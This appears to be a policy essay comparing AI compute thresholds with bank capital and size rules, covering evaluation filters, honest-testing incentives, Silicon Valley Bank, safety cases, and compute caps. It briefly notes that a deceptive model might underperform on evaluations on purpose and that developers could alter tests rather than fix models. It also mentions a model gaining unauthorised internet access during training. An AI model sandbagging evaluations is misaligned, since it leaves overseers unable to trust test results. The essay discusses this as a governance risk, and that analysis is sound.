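Improvements after training can also make both a model's compute figure and its test scores out of date. The better test software raised Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 percentage points without further training. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could gain as much from new software or tools after its evaluation. Its compute figure would stay below the EU threshold, and its old test scores would remain on file until someone tested it again.

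## Whether a compute threshold sets a minimum or only decides who is evaluated

A compute threshold can cover a model even if evaluators have misjudged it, but this helps only if the developer has duties that a good test result does not remove. Banks have such a duty under the leverage ratio, because the Basel Committee's *LEV20 Calculation*, the rulebook chapter that sets the minimum, contains no exemption for safe assets. Even a bank that owned only government bonds and could prove that none would default would need Tier 1 capital equal to at least 3% of its exposure.

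A bank must satisfy both the leverage ratio and the risk-based rule, so failing either one is a breach. Compute thresholds and evaluations mostly work in sequence instead. Training compute determines whether the developer must evaluate the model, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. A dangerous model can therefore go without safeguards if it falls below the threshold or if the evaluation misses the danger.

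### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend this sequence. They see a trade-off between how easily a regulator can measure an indicator and how closely it tracks risk. Training compute is easy to measure but tracks risk loosely, so they would attach only inexpensive and provisional requirements to it, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model. More expensive or permanent requirements should depend on a better indicator of risk, which for now means capability tests. In their view, a compute threshold should mainly help regulators see possible risks and make companies invest in understanding them.

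Heim and Koessler would let some precautions depend on compute alone, such as protecting a large training run against theft from the start. But they would let developers remove these precautions if evaluations later showed that the model did not need them. They interpret the EU's rebuttal procedure this way, and they thought companies should have had the same freedom to relax security under Executive Order 14110.

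They make an exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. Such a threshold could determine the required measures by itself, as in a proposal to require the largest cloud providers to check who their customers are.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim is one of its authors, so this is not independent support.

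Precautions that start with training would help when evaluations come too late, as in the Hugging Face incident, but not when an evaluation wrongly finds a model harmless, because the developer could then remove the precautions. Heim and Koessler's design relies on evaluations to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before the precautions are removed. They acknowledge that this is especially hard to prove, that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the results, and that a company or a deceptive model might underperform on purpose.

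The alternative is to keep safeguards on some harmless models indefinitely. Bank regulators accept a similar drawback, since a low-risk bank cannot get an exemption from the leverage ratio. But they have a better reason to trust their crude measure, because a bank's exposure roughly estimates how much it could lose. Capital equal to 3% of exposure covers a loss of 3% of exposure, whichever assets cause it. Training compute puts no limit on the harm a model could do, and a regulator cannot convert it into the right amount of protection.

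### What each design catches

Some invented error rates show how much the choice of design matters. Suppose there are 100 dangerous models. The compute threshold misses 30% of them, and evaluations would miss 20% if evaluators tested them all. If the errors are independent, evaluators miss the same share of models above and below the threshold:

| | Evaluation finds the danger | Evaluation misses the danger | Total |
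|---|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Below the compute threshold | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The filter requires safeguards only when both measures flag a model, so it catches 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the dangerous models. A rule with the same logic as the leverage ratio requires safeguards when either measure flags a model, so it misses only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% and catches 94%.

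Two groups of models account for the difference of 38. Fourteen are above the threshold but wrongly pass their evaluations. A rule requiring safeguards based on compute alone would cover them, raising the total from 56 to 70. The other 24 are below the threshold, so the regulator would catch them only by having smaller models tested too, which a filter is supposed to avoid. Removable precautions would cover all 70 models at first, but only 56 once the 14 misjudged models had passed and developers had removed the precautions from them.

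The filter's advantage is that it puts far fewer restrictions on harmless models. Suppose there are also 1,000 harmless models, of which 10% are above the threshold, and evaluations wrongly flag 5% of any harmless models they cover:

| When the regulator requires safeguards | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures flag the model | 56 | 5 | 170 |
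| Compute alone flags the model | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Either measure flags the model | 94 | 145 | 930 |

Of the 61 models restricted under the filter, 56 are dangerous, compared with 94 of the 239 restricted under the "either" rule. These figures support Heim and Koessler's preference for attaching only light requirements to compute.

The right choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from the filter to compute alone catches 14 more dangerous models and restricts 95 more harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the move is worthwhile if missing one dangerous model does at least seven times as much damage as restricting one harmless model. That seems likely for a cheap precaution such as better security, but it is less clear for a ban on release, which would deprive users of many harmless models.

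The results also depend on how many dangerous models both measures miss. If that number is *m*, the filter catches 50 + *m* and the "either" rule catches 100 − *m*. With *m* = 15, they catch 65 and 85 respectively. The largest possible value of *m* is 20, which gives 70 and 80.

More overlap helps the filter, because a larger share of the evaluators' mistakes then involves models that were already below the threshold, but it makes a backstop less useful. With the largest overlap, every model that evaluators misjudge is below the threshold, so acting on compute as well catches only the 80 that evaluations would catch alone. The true overlap is unknown. Small models with narrow skills increase it, while large models that behave differently during tests reduce it.

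The EU's designation procedure partly makes up for what its compute threshold misses. If the Commission designated 6 of the 24 models below the threshold whose danger an evaluation would reveal, the total caught would rise from 56 to 62. If it designated all 24, the total would be 80. However, it would first have to find them, and Article 52, as published by the European Commission, allows but does not require it to designate a model.

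Designation does not help with the 14 models above the threshold whose evaluations are wrong, because they are already in the systemic-risk class. Their developers could use the mistaken results to argue for removing them from it.

### Incentives to test honestly

Blum showed that a leverage ratio can encourage a bank to report its risk truthfully, partly by reducing what the bank saves through a false report. A compute threshold could have a similar effect on a developer, but only if it required safeguards that the developer would otherwise avoid by hiding a bad result.

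Suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous. Reporting this would cost it €60 million a year: €20 million for duties that apply to every systemic-risk model and €40 million for safeguards against the particular danger. If the developer hides the danger, the regulator has a 20% chance each year of finding out. The developer's annual turnover is €5 billion, so the maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, is €150 million.

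The developer saves €40 million by hiding the result. The fine would have to exceed 40 ÷ 0.2 = €200 million to deter it, which is above the maximum. Now suppose the law requires half of the safeguards for every model above the compute threshold. Hiding the result then saves only €20 million, so any fine above €100 million is enough, and the law deters the developer even though the regulator is no better at detecting hidden results.

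The rebuttal procedure can undo this effect. If the Commission accepts false results as proof that the model poses no systemic risk, the developer escapes both the ordinary duties and the safeguards, saving the full €60 million. The fine would then have to exceed €300 million to deter a false rebuttal. But a rebuttal gives the Commission a reason to examine the evidence. If careful examination raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine above €120 million would be enough.

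Under the current EU rules, the threshold probably has little effect on whether developers report evaluation results honestly. A developer that hides a result but stays in the class still pays for the ordinary duties, so those duties don't reduce what it saves by lying. The expensive safeguards mostly depend on what the evaluation finds. Cybersecurity is a partial exception because the developer must provide some of it whatever the result.

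Blum's other effect, that a bank with more capital has more to lose, has no direct counterpart either. A compute threshold tends to select developers with more money, because larger training runs cost more, but it does not give them more money to pay a fine. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market may deter developers more than a fine, because they would lose the income they expected from an expensive training run.

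In the United States, the effect is weaker still. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so with a 20% chance of detection the expected penalty is at most $200,000, far too little to offset a saving of tens of millions. A developer might not need to lie, since it could set its own capability thresholds high enough to avoid expensive safeguards.

Executive Order 14110 gave companies less reason to hide bad results because those results did not trigger any required safeguards, though a company might still have feared embarrassment or political pressure. The lack of required safeguards also meant that the reports led to little protection.

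Developers can also avoid bad results by testing less thoroughly. If safeguards depend on what a test finds, a more thorough test can only add to a developer's costs. Basing safeguards on compute weakens the incentive to test less, because the developer has to pay for them whatever the test finds. If the developer can remove the safeguards after a good result, it has a reason to run tests, but also a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to find anything.

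### Asset-size thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

American asset-size thresholds for banks resemble compute thresholds more closely than the leverage ratio does, because they determine which banks face stricter rules and supervision. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could still apply those standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, a power it describes as discretion to "rebut the statutory presumption".

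Under the 2018 law, a $150 billion bank was presumed not to need the stricter standards, and the regulator had to justify applying them. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer has to argue against a presumption that stricter rules apply.

In 2019, the Federal Reserve used this discretion to create four categories of large bank. Size determines a bank's category unless another measure of complexity puts it in one with stricter rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. The other measures include cross-border activity and reliance on short-term funding from large investors.

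Silicon Valley Bank grew through these thresholds quickly. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank's assets rose from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $16.1 billion to the deposit insurance fund.

In July 2018, the Federal Reserve had also raised the threshold for its own closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure concludes that this delayed stricter supervision of the bank by at least three years. From 2017 to 2020, scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% while the bank was growing. After the bank crossed the new threshold in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20, but some of the stricter rules still had long transition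 periods. The bank's first stress test by supervisors was due in 2024, the year after it failed.

Raising the EU's compute threshold would similarly risk delaying scrutiny of models between the old figure and the new one. However, AI regulators have an advantage because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training. The inspector general found that the Federal Reserve did not assemble the new supervisory team in time for Silicon Valley Bank's move to closer supervision. The Commission could start preparing when a developer notifies it of a planned training run.

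The bank failed despite closer scrutiny. At the time, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. But in August 2022 supervisors had given its capital the highest rating and rated its liquidity satisfactory. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action to make the bank fix the problems, and it failed before they delivered the action.

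When the bank repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress tests from July 2022, it responded partly by adopting less conservative assumptions. Earlier that year, it had dealt with a breach of its interest-rate limits by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. An AI developer that ran its own evaluations could similarly change a test instead of fixing the model. The size threshold had put the bank under closer supervision, but this could protect depositors only if supervisors acted on the problems they found.

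The Federal Reserve also estimated how the bank would have done under the rules in place before 2018. The bank would have met a 3% leverage ratio but failed the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals and other outflows under stress. Its liquidity coverage ratio was about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, below the required 100%. It would have passed the reduced version of the rule, which counts only 70% of the outflows.

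The old rules would have covered Silicon Valley Bank even though its assets never reached $250 billion, because they also applied the full liquidity requirement to banks with at least $10 billion of foreign exposure. The bank exceeded that figure in 2020. The Federal Reserve notes that the bank might have limited its size or foreign exposure to avoid the requirement.

Even the leverage ratio would therefore have missed this bank's main weakness, because a minimum requirement protects only against the risks it measures. The liquidity rule would have identified the right problem, but the bank could have met it in February with only about $14 billion more in liquid assets. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. The rule might have done more good by revealing the problem earlier, when the bank still had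 time to change its investments.

The importance of the 2018 changes is disputed. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, points out that the inspector general blames them only for weaker supervision while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. It argues that applying heavier rules to every bank above $100 billion would encourage mid-sized banks to grow so they could bear the cost. In Senate testimony, Kupiec (2023) said the bank's ordinary regulatory reports showed it was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023. Supervisors did not need stress tests or liquidity ratios to see this.

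The delay in closer supervision is well documented, but its effect on the bank's failure is much less certain. The Federal Reserve admits that it is hard to tell from a single failure how much blame belongs to the bank's managers, the rules and the supervisors. Its account also supports part of the critics' case, since supervisors knew about many of the problems well before the bank failed.

Of the three large banks that failed in 2023, only Silicon Valley Bank was subject to the enhanced standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. The size threshold applied to bank holding companies, so a bank without one could be outside the rules however large it was. After the failures, regulators focused on applying new proposals to every bank above $100 billion, including those without a holding company.

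### Scores for globally important banks

The Basel Committee uses a more detailed scope test to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage internationally. Its score combines a bank's size, complexity, cross-border activity, links to other institutions, and how hard its services would be to replace. Supervisors can also use judgement to add a bank that scores below the cut-off. The EU's criteria for designating an AI model similarly combine several factors and leave the final decision to the Commission.

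A bank's size score is its share of the total exposure of a large sample of banks. If a bank has 4% of the total and every bank in the sample doubles in size, it still has 4%. This avoids the ageing problem of a fixed compute threshold, but it makes a bank's score depend partly on what its competitors do.

A bank above the cut-off must meet a capital surcharge, half of which also applies to its leverage requirement. The bank cannot avoid the surcharge by showing that it is unlikely to fail, although it can shrink or simplify its business to lower its score. A scope test can therefore lead directly to a minimum requirement. Compute thresholds mostly lead to further tests and reports instead:

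| Rule | What applies above the threshold | Can proof of low risk remove it? | Can a regulator include cases below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Capital of at least 3% of exposure, at any size | No | Not applicable |
| US bank size thresholds | Stricter standards and supervision | No | Yes, for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion |
| Score for global banks | Capital surcharge | No | Yes |
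| EU compute threshold | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | Yes, in exceptional cases | Yes |
| US state compute thresholds | Publication and incident reports, with more duties for large developers | No | No |

### Duties that a good result does not remove

The analogy is strongest for duties that apply above the compute threshold whatever the evaluations show, such as incident reporting and, in the EU, protecting the model from theft. The EU duties are more demanding than the American ones, but a successful rebuttal removes them. A developer can't escape the American duties by showing that its model is harmless, which makes them closer to the leverage ratio in this respect.

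In the example with 100 dangerous models, these duties apply to all 70 above the threshold, including the 14 that pass their evaluations by mistake. Security could directly limit the harm from those 14. Someone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, so preventing theft is useful even if the developer does not know that the model is dangerous. If theft accounts for 30% of the expected harm from the 14 models, and the required security prevents half of the thefts, it would reduce that harm by 15%.

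Better security protects against fewer kinds of harm than bank capital, which absorbs losses from any source. It would not stop a paying customer from misusing a model through its normal service. Incident reports cover more kinds of harm, but they usually come only after something has gone wrong.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also treat a model's training compute as evidence that harm was foreseeable. A developer that had trained an unusually large model might then find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected dangerous capabilities. A good evaluation would help the developer defend itself, but the court could still find the developer liable.

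The weakness of this case is that the AI Act doesn't set a specific level for the fixed duties. It requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, whereas the Basel Committee specifies a 3% leverage ratio. Heim and Koessler think the EU's codes of practice should require stricter security and other protective measures for models that evaluations show to be more capable. That would avoid spending heavily on protecting harmless models, but it would leave a dangerous model with weaker security if its evaluation was wrong.

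## Proposals for duties set by compute alone

A law could require a specified level of protection for every model above a compute threshold, much as the Basel Committee sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3% for banks. Proposed duties that would apply regardless of evaluation results range from notifying a regulator to observing a worldwide ban on large training runs.

### Notice and security

Notifying the regulator before training is the least burdensome of these duties. Developers would have to complete some paperwork and trust officials with their plans. They would give notice before they had a model to test, so the duty would apply to large models whatever their later test results, but it would not make any of them safer.

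Protecting a model's parameters from theft is more demanding. Heim and Koessler would let developers relax this protection after a favorable evaluation. To make it a minimum requirement, lawmakers would have to remove that option and specify the protection, for instance by limiting who can copy the parameters. The requirement would then cover even dangerous models that passed their evaluations in error.

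The cost would be hardest to bear just above the threshold. Suppose the required security costs $5 million per model. At the 2024 prices used earlier, training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so security would add about 70% to the computing bill. At 10^26 FLOP, it would add only about 7%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the duties in Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal legislation would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test could cover a well-funded startup without revenue, which is exempt from the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with capability thresholds, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute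 over time.

### Tests at set increases in compute

Compute can also determine when a developer has to repeat its evaluations. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts for training efficiency. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

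Under a rule like this, a developer must run each test even if the model passed the previous one. If tests were required at every fourfold increase in compute, a developer that first tested a model at 10^25 FLOP would test it again at 4 × 10^25, 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26. The developer could discover a dangerous capability during training and stop.

But the intervals get longer as training continues. If training ends at 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, three quarters of the compute comes between the last two tests. With an interval of *k*, that share is

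1 − 1 ÷ *k*

A twofold interval would reduce it to half, but the developer would need seven tests instead of four. Each test would take specialists' time, and a partly trained model may need fine-tuning before its abilities show up in tests. More frequent tests also do not help much if they all miss the same danger.

Companies have since moved towards testing at particular stages of development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and again if a later version is materially more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies be legally required to assess risk each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally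 (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

These stages are easier to fit into a company's work than compute intervals, but they leave more room for argument. A developer could call a large increase in training an update to an existing model, whereas a compute interval would require a test either way.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

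Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The safety case covers how the developer will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave well. A colleague then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a new problem that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause all related runs.

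This procedure might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed about six weeks earlier would presumably have undermined the containment part of a safety case and led to a pause.

A good test result does not excuse a developer from writing a safety case, but the case still depends partly on evaluations, so a misleading result can make a weak argument convincing. Containment depends less on test results. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it is responsible to train frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

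OpenAI mostly uses capability rather than compute to decide when stricter safeguards apply. Its rule for monitoring training applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development once a system reaches "Critical" capability. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for "capability-based" national regulation.

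Lawmakers could keep the duty but have training compute alone trigger it. For example, they could prohibit live internet access during any training that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP. Developers could apply that rule before they had any test results. But the rule would not cover a smaller model that was good at hacking, and developers would need recorded or simulated websites to train larger models to use the web.

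OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the burden. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when OpenAI monitors inference (running a model to produce output), the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used. Tighter security also caused significant costs and delays. In August, many workloads remained paused while OpenAI upgraded the systems they ran on.

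Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build more capable ones. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* reports that it would last 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait, but the proposal does not offer a shorter one for good test results, so the wait would work as a minimum requirement once it applied. However, it would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, which someone would have to measure first.

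### One step or a rising requirement

The leverage ratio requires twice as much capital from a bank with twice the exposure. Most compute rules instead have a single step, with all the duties starting at once. Lawmakers could make a duty rise with compute, for example by requiring developers to spend 5% of a model's computing cost on security. Here is how that would compare with the $5 million requirement above, at the same 2024 prices:

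| Training compute (FLOP) | Computing cost | One-step rule | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | $6.2 million | None | $0.3 million |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.6 million | $5 million | $0.4 million |
| 10^26 | $69 million | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| 10^27 | $690 million | $5 million | $34.5 million |

The 5% rule gives developers no special reason to stay just below 10^25 FLOP. It also makes errors in compute estimates matter less. If a developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 9 × 10^24, it would avoid the whole $5 million under the one-step rule, but would spend about 18% too little under the 5% rule.

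But spending is a poor measure of protection. Nobody can say how many thefts a 5% security budget would prevent, and a developer could meet the requirement with wasteful spending.

Monitoring is better suited to a requirement that rises with compute, because a model that produces more text gives the monitor more to read. If a model used 1.5 × 10^24 operations to generate text during reinforcement learning, monitoring at OpenAI's estimated rate would add 3 × 10^23 operations. A law could require developers to monitor all of this activity, rather than to use a certain amount of compute on monitoring.

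### Caps on training compute

A cap prohibits training above a certain amount of compute, regardless of evaluation results. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) proposed three tiers. Regulators would leave models below a "danger threshold" alone and oversee those above it. Training above a higher "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, would be forbidden. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), an international consortium could still develop models above that level. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out the idea as a draft treaty, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

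The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published another draft in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has two main thresholds and a separate limit on post-training, which is further training of a finished model:

| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
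| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

MIRI argues mainly that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. An evaluation could therefore come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. On this view, a ban that exempted models with good test results would not serve its purpose.

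The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach it after about 2.4 trillion training tokens. MIRI set it slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach it. The same chips would need almost two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so someone with a small hidden cluster could not break the ban quickly.

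The separate post-training limit covers models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Many are openly available, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but MIRI thinks they can prevent large modifications. Giving DeepSeek-V3 reinforcement learning in the same proportion as R1 would take about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the limit. The preference training that AllenAI applied to Tülu 405B took only 5 × 10^20 FLOP and would remain legal.

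Supporters of caps disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the four with numerical thresholds would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Training compute for leading models grows by that factor of a thousand in about five years. Two proposals, one led by Miotti and the other by Aguirre, would regulate training from 10^25 FLOP and ban it above 10^27. Miotti's ban threshold is a thousand times the initial one he proposed with Wasil in 2023.

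Better training methods weaken any fixed threshold, including a cap, so MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. That could keep the cap effective for longer, but governments would have to police ideas and small experiments, which are much harder to find than large training runs.

Even the compute limit would be hard to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests controlling the supply of chips, licensing access to them, or building limits into the hardware so that large clusters work only with authorisation. These measures could reach developers who would never voluntarily report a training run, but they would require extensive cooperation between governments and chip manufacturers.

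In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. MIRI's answer is an international agreement, which would bind those states too if they joined and complied. Amodei's objection is serious, even though his company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in continuing to build AI.

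Some supporters of slowing AI think the United States could limit compute on its own without falling behind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It concludes that restricting American companies' compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, a company that lost half its computing power would fall about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. A unilateral cap at 10^24, MIRI's figure, would be far more severe, so ChinaTalk's conclusion does not apply to it.

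### Caps based on something else

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, defines its ban by capability. It would prohibit systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition would cover a dangerous small model, but a developer might not learn until after training that it had broken the law. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set clear rules.

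OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 and a recent model had about 0.76. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

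Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would not weaken just because developers found more efficient ways to train. But developers use different test data, and a model can become more capable through longer reasoning without any improvement in perplexity. Developers would also have to forecast perplexity before training, whereas they can calculate compute from their plans. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, so errors in those evaluations could still affect the resulting limit.

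### When a compute minimum binds

American regulators lowered their leverage requirement partly because they thought a backstop should not bind so often. A duty to notify the regulator or protect a model's parameters would be a light burden for a leading developer. But a cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop every leading developer from training another model at its current scale, so it would not be a backstop in the usual sense.

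Harmless models would bear much of this burden. Suppose a share *p* of the models above a cap would each cause a disaster costing *H*, while each of the others would provide benefits worth *B*. If the ban prevented all of them, it would do more good than harm when

*H* ÷ *B* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a cap that blocks it has a positive expected value only if the harm would be more than 99 times the benefit of a harmless model. At a 0.01% chance, the harm would have to be more than 9,999 times the benefit. Supporters of a cap think human extinction is a real possibility, and most people would consider that more than 9,999 times as bad as losing one useful model. Critics can reply that the chance of disaster is much smaller, that AI might prevent other disasters, or that a cap would fail to stop the most reckless developers.

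Just as banks adjust what they hold when the leverage ratio binds, a developer at a compute cap would look for improvements that did not count towards it. A trained model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^24 operations to produce 50 million answers of 100,000 tokens each. That is as much compute as MIRI's training limit allows, but it would not count as training if the developer used the answers only to serve customers.

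Limiting the speed of computing clusters could restrict this kind of substitution, because the limit applies whatever the chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two proposals that would ban clusters above 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second. Lifland, who works on AI forecasting, instead favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research and development. He estimates from modelling that a six-week delay to one pre-training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continued, though he thinks this is slightly too low. These wider limits would be harder to get around, but they would also restrict more uses of compute that are harmless.

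A binding minimum can also reduce the incentive to measure risk carefully. A bank that already needs 30 of capital under the leverage ratio gains nothing by showing that its risk-based requirement should be 15 instead of 25. A developer that must provide the same security regardless of its test results has similarly little reason to invest in showing that its model is safe. Under a complete ban, better evaluations would not help it get permission to train the model.

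Supporters of modest minimum duties can answer this by requiring evaluations separately and making further safeguards depend on the results. The basic security would stay in place even after a good result, and a bad result would add to the developer's duties. Lifland, who favors a cap, expects that disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough will be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He would rather limit compute than make training depend on companies' safety improvements.
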